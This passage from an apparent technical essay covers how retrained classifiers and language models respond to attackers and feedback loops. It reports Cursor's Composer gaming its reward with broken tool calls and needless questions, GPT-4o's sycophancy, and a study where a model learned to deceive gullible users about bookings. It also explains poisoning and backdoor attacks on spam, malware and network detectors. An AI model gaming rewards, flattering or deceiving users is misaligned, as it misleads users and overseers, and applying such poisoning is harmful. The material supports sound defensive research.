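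At that point, attackers who ignore the classifier write prompts 100 words longer than ordinary ones, and those who react to it write prompts 400 words longer, so the estimate of 250 words matches neither group. An operator could get the same stabilising effect by including a fixed collection of in-house attacks in every training set, but the classifier would then fit the current attacks less closely.

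### Simulating the reaction before release

In all of these examples, the operator has to deploy a version to learn how people react to it. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, instead simulate the attacker during training. Their method, RAD, starts with an ordinary training set of harmful and harmless examples, such as spam and legitimate email, and repeats three steps:

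1. Train a classifier on all the data gathered so far.
2. For each original harmful example, compute how the attacker would alter it to get past this classifier.
3. Add the altered examples that are not already in the training set, and stop if there are none.

If there are only finitely many possible inputs, repeated retraining must eventually settle, because the attacker runs out of new examples. In experiments by Li and colleagues, this took 5 to 20 rounds.

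When RAD stops, the training set already contains the attacker's best reply to the final classifier for every original harmful example. The training loss therefore includes the loss on all those replies, along with the loss on older ones. Since losses cannot be negative,

lowest possible adversarial risk ≤ adversarial risk of the final classifier ≤ final training loss.

Adversarial risk here is the loss on the training set after the simulated attacker has altered the harmful examples. Suppose the original set contains 100 spam messages, RAD adds 400 altered ones, and the final classifier wrongly passes 6 of the 500. At most 6 of the original 100 can get past it after the attacker alters them, because any altered message that gets past it must be among those 6. If the classifier passed 150 of the 500, the bound would still hold but would be useless, since there are only 100 original messages.

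The guarantee covers only the training examples, so new spam could still evade the filter more successfully. It also depends on keeping every altered example at full weight. Li and colleagues note that the guarantee no longer holds if an operator removes or reweights some of them, for example to restore the original balance between spam and legitimate email. Sangfor's system keeps only some of the attacks that its guardrail already handles, so a guarantee of this kind would not apply to it.

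RAD also assumes that the simulated attacker is at least as good as the real one. Li and colleagues model an attacker who wants each example to look as harmless as possible but pays a cost for changing it. If *f*(*x*) is the classifier's harmfulness score and *c*(*x*, *x*₀) is the cost of changing *x*₀ into *x*, the attacker minimises

*f*(*x*) + *c*(*x*, *x*₀).

A computer can find the best alteration exactly for simple classifiers, but this may be computationally intractable for others. In those cases, Li and colleagues use a search that improves one feature of the example at a time and restarts from several random points. The bound then becomes probabilistic and allows for the chance that the search misses the best alteration.

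The researchers tested RAD on email from the energy company Enron and on handwritten digits. RAD kept accuracy high however small the simulated attacker's penalty for making changes, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy on unaltered examples. In one test, it still worked when the penalty followed a different formula from the one RAD assumed. The researchers also used 10 spam and phishing emails that volunteers had altered to get past a filter. The volunteers were much less effective than the automated attacker, and training on a model of their behaviour made the classifier more robust.

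These results support RAD for attackers who disguise known examples. A simulator built for email cannot generate a technique its designers left out, such as moving the message into an image. The bound does not cover an attacker who uses such a technique, even after RAD has stopped finding new attacks.

### Chasing the latest attack

RAD never discards an old attack. A game with two attacks and two defences shows what can happen to an operator who does. Suppose attackers can disguise a request as role-play or write it in a cipher, and the operator can train a classifier on either. These are hypothetical attack success rates:

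| Classifier | Role-play attacks | Cipher attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play | 10% | 90% |
| Trained on ciphers | 90% | 10% |

Attackers begin with role-play, so the operator trains the model on role-play. The attackers switch to ciphers, the operator trains a new version on ciphers alone, and the attackers return to role-play. Each update cuts the success rate of the latest attack from 90 to 10 percent, so any single update would look excellent in a report. But each time the attackers switch, their success rate returns to 90 percent, and they can repeat this forever with only two techniques.

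Keeping the old attacks in the training set ends the cycle if one classifier can learn to block both old and new attacks. If training on the combined data lowers the success rate of each to 15 percent, attackers gain nothing by switching between them. The retrained classifier does slightly worse against the latest attack than one trained only on that attack would, but much better against the next one.

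Sometimes one classifier cannot learn to block both techniques, for example because it would then block too many harmless prompts. The operator could instead keep both versions and send each prompt to one at random. Either attack would then succeed 50 percent of the time instead of 90 percent. But an attacker who can resubmit a failed prompt, with a new random choice each time, would succeed within two tries 75 percent of the time. Random choice therefore works better if the service also limits repeated attempts.

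*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that a similar cycle can occur in a simple linear classifier. Suppose a feature averages 0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, and an attacker can shift it by up to 1 in any example. If the classifier associates high values with the first class, the attacker shifts that class's average to −0.5 and the other's to 0.5. Training on the shifted data teaches the classifier the opposite rule. The attacker then reverses the shift, and retraining restores the original rule.

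This game does have a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Balcan and colleagues prove that the classifier at equilibrium ignores every feature that the attacker can push across the boundary in this way. The operator can train such a classifier by calculating the strongest attack on each candidate and minimising the resulting loss, instead of training against the strongest attack on the previous version. In their experiments, the alternating method did not settle, and the equilibrium classifier was robust.

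Language-model training can alternate in the same way. In *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender together, the attacker stays fixed while the defender learns to answer its prompts safely, and then the attacker trains against the updated defender. *DACE* (2026) also alternates, but reports that attackers trained this way tend to settle on a few successful techniques, while the defender forgets how to counter earlier ones. It therefore also trains the defender on a pool of past attacks and rewards the attacker for variety. CoER and ARLAS keep past attackers for a similar reason.

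Older data can also help when the operator has no explicit attacker to model. Khorsandi and colleagues study retraining on equal parts of the last two rounds of data. In a version of the theory with a different measure of sensitivity, this raises the limit on the convergence factor from 1 to about 1.155. In a credit-scoring simulation, using two rounds instead of one nearly halved the change in loss that each deployment caused, especially early on. Adding more rounds helped further, but with diminishing returns, and training time and memory kept growing.

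Overshooting and runaway also need different remedies. In the prompt-length example with ε = −1.2, training on the last two rounds makes the estimate settle near 0.45. With ε = 1.2, the estimate still runs away because both rounds pull it in the same direction.

### How far real classifiers meet the conditions

The convergence theorem assumes that a small change in the model's parameters changes people's behavior only slightly, but a classifier that either blocks or passes a prompt can violate that assumption. People share a jailbreak that scores just below the blocking threshold because it works, then abandon it when a tiny change in the parameters moves its score just above.

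*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses Wisconsin schools, which offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than students just above it. No finite ε can describe such a jump, and a stable model may not exist.

The two researchers use a small example to show how retraining on all past outcomes, rather than only the latest, can make predictions settle. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is at most ½ and 0 whenever it is higher. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining on only the latest outcome gives the predictions 0, 1, 0, 1, repeating forever. Retraining on the average of all past outcomes gives 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, and the predictions approach ½. Yet ½ is not a stable point, because deploying it produces an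 outcome of 1.

A mixture of versions does become stable. In a mixture, the operator picks one of the past models at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. Farina and Perdomo prove that many common training methods lead to such a mixture, however people react, if the methods have low regret. Regret is the amount by which the total loss of the deployed models exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight. After *T* rounds, the mixture of all the deployed models is within regret/*T* of stability, on average over the data.

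This result holds without a limit on ε, but it guarantees a weaker kind of stability. The mixture may still contain bad versions, and each version may provoke a different attack. After *T* deployments using gradient descent on an ordinary convex loss, the remaining gap is at most 1.5*GD*/√*T*, where *G* is the maximum gradient size and *D* is the width of the parameter range. If *GD* is 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 takes 22,500 deployments, or more than 400 years of weekly releases.

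*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces this number with a method that repeatedly cuts away part of the range of possible parameters. For *d* parameters and a target gap of δ, the method needs roughly *d* log(1/δ) deployments, and no method can do much better in the worst case when δ is small. This is a large saving for a model with ten parameters. Because the number of deployments grows with *d*, the method is impractical for a classifier with a billion parameters unless the operator adjusts only a few numbers, such as thresholds.

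They also show that under the original theorem's assumptions, an operator can replace a mixture of this slightly stricter kind with one stable model by averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture. This works even when εβ/γ is exactly 1, which earlier methods could not handle. When εβ/γ is clearly above 1, finding a single stable model is a PPAD-hard problem, and no efficient general method is known for such problems.

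Neural networks also fail to meet the condition of strong convexity. Swapping two units in a network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the predictions, so the loss cannot have a single lowest point. Khorsandi and colleagues build on earlier work that requires strong convexity only in the predictions, which squared error satisfies even when a neural network makes the predictions. Their theorem still assumes that averaging two available prediction functions gives another available one, and that each round of training finds the best available function. A network of fixed size trained by gradient descent does not guarantee either assumption.

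In *SPRINT-SVRG*, Xie and Zhu (2025) drop the assumption of convexity and prove a weaker guarantee. Their method reaches only a neighbourhood of a point where the gradient is zero on the model's own data, and the neighbourhood grows with ε. The model at that point need not have the lowest loss. They do remove an additional error that grew with gradient noise in earlier guarantees for non-convex losses. If people react strongly to a neural network, the result still allows its parameters to keep changing.

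Perdomo and colleagues first assume that the operator sees the whole distribution D(θ), and then consider finite samples. With enough examples per round, retraining still enters a small region around the stable point and stays there, but the proof requires ε to be below γ/(2β), half the previous limit. The number of examples the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of features. With 20 features and one outcome to predict, halving the size of the region multiplies the required sample by 2²¹, or about two million. Farina and Perdomo give much better sample requirements for retraining on all past data, again for a mixture of models.

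An operator who learns of ten jailbreaks a week has far too few examples for the original guarantee. Generating synthetic variations does not solve this, because a thousand variations on one jailbreak contain little information about what other attackers are doing.

The original theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. Attackers who discover a new technique violate this assumption, because they can use it against old versions of the model too. Farina and Perdomo extend their results to data that depend on every model deployed so far, and to several operators whose models influence the same people. The first extension could cover attackers who learn from each release, and the second those who move to another company's chatbot when one blocks them.

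Neither extension gives the value of ε for a particular service, so an operator has to estimate it from tests and past releases. If successive updates have alternated between too strict and too lenient, smaller updates or older data may help. If the classifier and the attackers keep moving in the same direction, the operator needs training data unaffected by the classifier.

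## How updates go wrong without an attacker

Retraining can damage a model even when nobody is reacting to it or trying to influence it. Training on a new attack changes parameters that the model also uses for old attacks and harmless inputs. If the training set contains no old attacks or harmless inputs, the training loss does not rise when the model starts getting them wrong.

### Forgetting old attacks

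Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured it by training an image classifier to resist one attack on small pictures, then fine-tuning it on three more in turn, using only the newest attack each time. The first attack limits the total change to a picture, the second moves pixels around, the third limits the change to each pixel separately, and the fourth alters colours. The table gives the percentage of pictures the classifier labelled correctly after each stage.

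| Latest attack in training | Unaltered pictures | Total change | Moved pixels | Per-pixel change | Altered colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 |
| Moved pixels | 80.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 |
| Per-pixel change | 88.0 | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 |
| Altered colours | 90.4 | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 |

Training the classifier on images attacked by moving pixels raised its accuracy against that attack from 2.1 to 54.5 percent, but two updates later accuracy had fallen to 3.9 percent. The same training lowered accuracy by 24 points against the first attack and by 10 points on unaltered pictures. Both recovered in the next round, which trained on the per-pixel attack, probably because that attack resembles the first one. Forgetting therefore depends partly on which attack comes next.

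At the end, the classifier was correct on 69 percent of pictures altered by the newest attack and 90 percent of unaltered pictures, but on only 2.5 percent when an attacker could choose whichever of the four attacks worked best on each picture. An operator who checked only the first two figures might be satisfied with the classifier.

*Defense without Forgetting* (2024) found that a model trained on a sequence of attacks without special protection forgot the earlier ones, whatever the sequence's length or order. Forgetting seemed worse when difficult attacks came before easy ones.

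### Replaying old data

The usual remedy is replay, or including old examples in each new round of training. Dai and colleagues tried two forms. In the more thorough one, they ran every known attack on each picture and trained on whichever did the most damage. After training on all four attacks, the classifier still got 57.5 percent of pictures right when the attack moved pixels, and 36 percent when the attacker could choose among the attacks. But the last round of training took 8.5 hours instead of 3.1, and accuracy on unaltered pictures was 83.6 percent instead of 90.4.

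The faster version used one attack per batch of pictures and picked attacks with high error rates more often. Its last round took only 2.3 hours, but its two accuracy figures under attack were lower, at 44.8 and 29.4 percent.

Replay can also weaken the defence against the new attack. Training only on the new per-pixel attack gave 41.6 percent accuracy against it, compared with 36.9 percent for thorough replay and 33.4 percent for the less thorough form. *Defense without Forgetting* reports a similar drop for its own replay method.

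Ming and colleagues found that replay should include examples the model already handles well. In one test, they trained Sangfor's guardrail only on the new gambling examples that the deployed version got wrong or classified with low confidence. Compared with their usual mixture, this lowered the F1 score on gambling from 98.6 to 90.1 and raised the false positive rate from 1.5 to 8.8 percent. The easy examples seem to help preserve the model's existing decision boundary.

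Sangfor also limits forgetting. Its system releases a new version only if that version scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. The system measures the loss against the version in use, so a loss of 4 points per round would pass every time and add up to 24 points after six rounds. This didn't happen in the six recorded updates, but an operator could prevent it by comparing each new version with the best earlier score.

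When a version narrowly misses the limits, the system briefly trains it with reinforcement learning on all the data gathered so far. In the role-play update, this replay raised the score on every threat already in the training data by between 1.4 and 5 points. But replay protects only abilities that have stored examples, and the score on requests disguised as mathematics, which the training data did not yet cover, fell from 73.2 to 68.7.

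Another approach is to change fewer parameters. *AdaptiveGuard* keeps its original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones on each new jailbreak. Its F1 score on 954 ordinary prompts rose or fell by at most 0.4 points. But the experiment restarted from the same checkpoint for each of the ten attack types, so it does not show whether small losses would build up over ten successive updates.

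### Regressions behind a better average

A new version of a model can have a lower error rate than the old one and still fail on inputs that the old one handled. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared seven published image classifiers designed to resist attacks in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. They replaced each classifier with each of the others in turn and counted the pictures on which an attack failed against the old classifier but succeeded against the new one. Even when the new classifier was more robust overall, this happened for roughly 2 to 6 percent of pictures.

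In one replacement, the error rate under attack fell from 41.55 to 40.65 percent. Behind this small improvement, 6.3 percent of pictures had become vulnerable and 7.2 percent had become safe:

41.55 + 6.30 − 7.20 = 40.65.

These classifiers were designed separately, so successive versions of one model may differ less. Still, an attacker who keeps a list of failed attempts has good reason to retry them after every release.

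To reduce regressions, Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned the new classifier with a penalty for departing from the old one's outputs wherever the old one was right. They compared an earlier method, which uses unaltered pictures for both training and the penalty, with their own, which uses attacked pictures for both. The results for the same replacement, in percent of pictures, were as follows:

| Update method | Error on unaltered pictures | Regressions on unaltered pictures | Error under attack | Regressions under attack |
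|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement without fine-tuning | 12.9 | 3.3 | 40.7 | 6.3 |
| Fine-tuning on unaltered pictures | 6.8 | 1.2 | 66.1 | 26.1 |
| Fine-tuning on attacked pictures | 11.3 | 2.3 | 40.5 | 6.0 |

Fine-tuning on unaltered pictures gives excellent results in the first two columns of figures but very poor ones in the last two. An operator who tested only ordinary inputs would choose it. Fine-tuning on attacked pictures avoids the poor results, but it removed few of the regressions under attack, and in another replacement it raised them from 4 to 5 percent. It also requires the operator to run the old model throughout training and to choose how heavily to weight the penalty. Too much weight would limit the new version's improvement.

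Dai and colleagues use a penalty that doesn't need the old model. It grows with the distance that an attack can move the classifier's outputs. If *h*(*x*) is the list of scores for a picture *x*, and *x*′ is an altered copy that the attack allows, training minimises

loss under attack + λ × average over pictures of the largest ‖*h*(*x*′) − *h*(*x*)‖.

λ sets the weight of the penalty. Dai and colleagues prove that the gap between the losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the outputs, plus a term that shrinks as the number of pictures grows. If neither attack can move the outputs far, a classifier that resists one should do nearly as well against the other.

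Adding this penalty to the less demanding form of replay raised final accuracy on images with moved pixels from 44.8 to 58.5 percent, and accuracy against an attacker who could choose among the attacks from 29.4 to 34.9 percent. The penalty roughly doubled initial training time, from 8.7 to 17.2 hours, and added about an hour to the last update. With the penalty but no replay, accuracy on moved pixels still fell to 25.8 percent. On two other image collections, training a new classifier from scratch on all the attacks worked better than updating the old one.

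Language models show a similar pattern when researchers train them to refuse jailbreaks. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran two rounds in which one model invented jailbreaks and another learned to refuse them. To limit forgetting, they started each round of refusal training from the original model instead of the latest version. They also mixed in 20,000 ordinary conversations and XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Because they had trained the model on XSTest, they could no longer use it as an independent check for excessive refusals.

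The first round cut the attacker's success rate from 73 to 4 percent. The attacker then raised it to 9 percent, and the second round cut it to 7. The model's average score on eleven general benchmarks hardly changed, from 56.2 to 56.3, because gains on some benchmarks offset losses on others. Its score fell from 75.4 to 68.5 on school mathematics and from 60.1 to 54.1 on following instructions. One programming score fell from 57.2 to 50.6, while another rose from 28.7 to 42.7. Either the refusals or the added conversations could have caused these changes.

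### Cursor's real-time reinforcement learning

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, in five-hour rounds. In each round, it collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and turns their reactions into rewards. It can release several versions a day if they pass its regression tests.

As with the Tab model, this speed lets Cursor train almost entirely on data from the current checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues say that even with current data the rewards are noisy and require large batches, and that older data would make training harder. Older data would also raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. For example, if an old version asked users too few questions, its data would favour asking more. A newer version might already ask enough, and the old data would push it to ask too many.

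Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. According to the company, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response delays fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two figures measure users' reactions, the same kind of evidence that supplies the rewards, so they would not reveal a fault that users failed to notice, such as an edit that introduced a bug nobody found for months.

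Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which the model increased its reward without doing better work. One was the habit of making invalid tool calls on difficult tasks, which Cursor had encouraged by discarding those examples. Suppose a successful task earns 1, a failed one costs 1, and the model has a 20 percent chance of success. Trying has an expected reward of

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

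Broken calls carried no penalty, so training made genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely without discouraging broken calls, and the share of broken calls grew. The rewards explain this behaviour without assuming intent, although Cursor calls it deliberate. When Cursor counted invalid calls as failures, a broken call in this example received a penalty of 1, which is worse than the average result of trying.

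The other case was harder to fix. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so a bad edit could lower it but a clarifying question could not. Composer began to ask questions in place of risky edits. Cursor could not count all questions as failures, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. The reward was flawed because the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited anything. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and changed the reward to stabilise that share. Jackson and colleagues do not give the new formula.

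They argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will complain. This is a good argument when users can judge the result, as they usually can when an agent refuses to edit a file. It is much weaker for harms that users don't notice, or that they even enjoy.

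Simulated training produces similar faults. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. The model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times used none of its tools except the terminal. Cursor monitors for such habits and occasionally adds rewards to correct them. It also penalises some faults directly, such as leaving a to-do list unfinished. Even in simulation, Cursor updates the model's parameters partway through long tasks to keep the training data close to what the current model would produce.

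### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and users at first seemed to like the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic (too ready to please the user). Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

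The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

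A hypothetical example shows how adding a useful signal could do this. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the total rewards are

honest: 0.8 − 0.4*w*
flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

The honest answer gets a higher reward until *w* reaches about 0.29. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, even though the primary signal's scores for both answers have not changed.

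OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But these tests use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn approval could be expected to do well. The release process had no test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

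Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these few people's impressions against the update's good test results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from users' feedback and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the written instructions that accompany every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

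OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change may have contributed. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that this probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A shorter OpenAI statement published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs signal is a plausible but unproven cause. Neither suggests that anyone manipulated the ratings.

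In the first statement, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to adjust its training and system prompts against sycophancy. The longer account added changes to how it approves releases:

- OpenAI would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy, improve its other evaluations and A/B tests, and give more weight to hands-on testing.
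- For some updates, it would let volunteers try the model before release.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first of these, if taken seriously, would have changed the outcome in April, because it lets testers' impressions outweigh favourable ratings. The sycophancy tests would help only if they could detect behaviour that appears only with some users.

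### Learning whom to manipulate

Researchers had examined that possibility in 2024, using language models to play the users. The simulated users talked to a smaller model about topics such as personal problems, politics and bookings, and a feedback model rated each conversation from the user's point of view. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the smaller model on them, and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour became much more common. For example, the model learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had not.

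The researchers then made most of the users harder to fool. Even when only 2 percent of users were gullible, the model learned to manipulate them while behaving normally with almost everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change, because the test questions did not seem to come from a gullible user.

Neither of two remedies solved the problem. Adding examples of harmless behaviour to the training data helped only slightly, even when they made up most of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training helped in some cases but could produce subtler manipulation. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model then tried to persuade users that they had not wanted to book.

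The simulated users may have been easier to exploit than real ones, and their messages contained clear signs of gullibility. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so if even 0.1 percent were as gullible, that would be half a million people. A memory feature could also give a model the kind of personal information that the simulated users included in their messages.

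*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a more general explanation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The paper proves that this training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among the original model's highest-scoring answers than among all its answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to questions with false premises, and 30 of them accept the premise. Training towards the 10 highest-scoring answers pushes that rate from 30 percent towards 50 percent if 5 of the 10 accept the premise, and down towards 20 percent if only 2 do.

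In the first case, agreement could rise even if most people preferred corrections, because the result depends on which answers score highest. An operator can check for this before training by sampling answers from the current model, scoring them with the planned reward, and comparing the share of agreeing answers among the top scorers with the share among all samples. To catch targeted manipulation, the operator would have to make this comparison separately for different kinds of users, since manipulation aimed at 2 percent of users would hardly affect the overall figures.

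## How an attacker moves a model through its training data

Cursor's and OpenAI's faulty updates were trained on data from users who, as far as either company reports, meant no harm. An attacker who can add to the same data can choose what goes wrong. Researchers developed many of the methods for doing this on spam filters and network monitors before others tried them on language models. The arithmetic in these older systems is simple enough to calculate how much poisoned data an attack needs.

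### False labels

The most direct method is to teach the model wrong answers. If a spam filter learns partly from a "report spam" button, as Gmail's does, an attacker can use a group of accounts to report a competitor's newsletter as spam or mark the attacker's own spam as legitimate.

False labels do particular damage to a model that learns one task after another. In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) trained image classifiers on a series of tasks and added mislabelled pictures from an earlier task to the data for a later one. Mislabelled pictures amounting to about 1 percent of the data could make a classifier forget the earlier task, while its performance on other tasks might look normal. They did much less harm when a model trained on all the tasks at once. A likely reason is that the later data contain few correct examples of the old task to counteract the false ones. A spam filter that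 learned about fake invoices in January and retrains in March on parcel scams alone would be vulnerable.

To limit forgetting, some classifiers in these experiments were trained with a penalty on changing parameters that mattered to old tasks, and others replayed imitations of old data generated by a second model. Neither method stores real examples from earlier tasks. Stored examples with confirmed labels would at least put some correct answers back into each round of training.

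To guard against false labels, an operator can have someone other than the sender confirm each one. Suppose 10 percent of labellers are malicious and the operator assigns every message to three labellers at random. The majority is then wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 percent instead of 10. This triples the work, and it fails if attackers can choose which messages they label.

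The operator can also discard examples that lie far from others with the same label, since a fake invoice marked as legitimate may look unlike most legitimate mail. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied learners that remove outliers this way before training. They calculated an approximate upper limit on the loss that a broad family of attacks could cause, and constructed an attack that nearly reached it. An operator can run the same calculation on a particular dataset to estimate how much protection outlier removal gives. But the calculation only covers an attacker who poisons a fixed dataset once, and outlier removal does little against poison that resembles ordinary data.

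### Correctly labelled examples that mislead

An attacker can also poison a spam filter with messages that are correctly labelled as spam. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) did this to SpamBayes, a filter downloaded more than 700,000 times. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrained the filter on everyone's mail and labelled every attack message as spam.

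SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in the two kinds of mail. If the word appears in a share *s* of spam and a share *h* of legitimate messages, its raw score is

*s* / (*s* + *h*).

The filter pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the scores of the most informative words into a score for the whole message. In a training set with 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a supplier's name that appears in 10 legitimate messages and no spam has a raw score of 0. If an attacker sends 101 spam messages containing the name, the share of spam that contains it rises to 101/5,101 and its raw score rises to 0.91. Future mail from that supplier then looks more like spam, although every label in the training set is correct.

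An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can do this by targeting words from across the language. Nelson and colleagues filled their attack messages with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups. With 101 of these messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail. They judged that a filter this inaccurate would not benefit most users. A standard English dictionary worked less well than the Usenet list because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

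The attacker controlled 1 percent of the messages but far more than 1 percent of the words. At 2 percent of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. An operator who limits the number of messages per sender would therefore also have to limit the length of each message.

A second attack targeted one future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guessed some of the words it would contain and sent spam full of them. With 300 attack messages and a filter trained on 5,000 messages, guessing 30 percent of the words changed the classification of 60 percent of the targets. The experiment used only 20 target emails, so the percentage is rough.

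### Rejecting examples that harm a test model

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence that measures how each new message affects a small test filter. It trains one filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compares their mistakes on 50 other messages. It does this with five random samples and rejects the new message if it causes too many extra mistakes on average.

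Every dictionary-attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these figures caught every attack message without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

The defence failed against the targeted attack because the attack was aimed at an email that had not yet arrived. Training on a message full of a competitor's product names has little effect on how well the filter classifies 50 test emails that never mention them. Adding likely targets to the test set would help, but the operator would have to guess which emails an attacker wants to block.

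The method also needs several training runs for every candidate message. These take little compute for a filter that counts words in 20 emails, but a lot for a language model. The method works partly because the training set is small enough for one message to change the result visibly. Among 10,000 messages, the effect of one might be too small to measure, even if a hundred similar messages together do serious damage.

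The researchers also tried recalculating the filter's thresholds after each round of training. They trained on half the data and used the other half to choose scores that separated spam from legitimate mail. In a preliminary test, the filter no longer put legitimate mail in the spam folder, but it classified almost all spam as "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

### Hiding false labels and backdoors

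Liu and Ditzler found a way to get the effect of false labels without changing any. A training step depends on an example only through its gradient, the direction in which that example pushes the parameters. Their attack makes small changes to pictures from the current task until the gradients nearly match those of mislabelled pictures from an old task:

gradient(altered new picture, true label) ≈ gradient(old picture, false label).

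Training on the altered pictures then pushes the model to forget the old task. A person checking the labels would find nothing wrong, and automatic screening detected these pictures less reliably than the mislabelled ones. But the attacker must know the model well enough to calculate its gradients, which is much harder from outside a commercial service.

*Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) considers backdoors that enter a malware detector through correctly labelled files. An attacker plants an unusual pattern of features in harmless files. The detector learns to associate the pattern with harmless files, and the attacker later adds it to malware. Regular retraining makes this easier because operators look for unfamiliar files to train on, such as those from a newly released application. A planted file is unfamiliar too, so a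 system that detects change may select it for training.

Yudin and colleagues try to separate poisoned files from honest new ones by adding random noise to each file and measuring how much the detector's output changes. They expect the output to change most for poisoned files, because noise can destroy the pattern and flip the decision. It should change less for honest new files and least for familiar ones. Preliminary results on network traffic and Android malware showed a strong difference between poisoned and honest new files.

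The operator has to tune the amount of noise, because too little leaves the pattern intact and too much disturbs every file. In the experiments, the detector had already learned the backdoor. A clean detector has no such association for the noise to disrupt when the first planted files arrive, so this method may work better for finding an existing backdoor than for keeping one out.

### Gradual shifts in what counts as normal

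An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when something differs too much from that. It doesn't need examples of attacks, but someone who can slowly change the data it treats as normal can make an attack look normal.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examines a detector for large communication networks. The detector uses principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic. It subtracts those patterns from new traffic and raises an alarm if much remains. An attacker who plans to flood a route can send bursts of meaningless traffic along it the week before. The bursts add variation, so the next round of training includes them among the normal patterns, and the flood then leaves too little unexplained traffic to trigger an alarm.

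A sudden burst might attract attention, so *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009), by the same group, spread the poisoning over several rounds of retraining. The attacker begins with a little extra traffic and increases it after each update, once the detector accepts the previous amount. This "boiling frog" attack took moderately longer but needed much less injected traffic.

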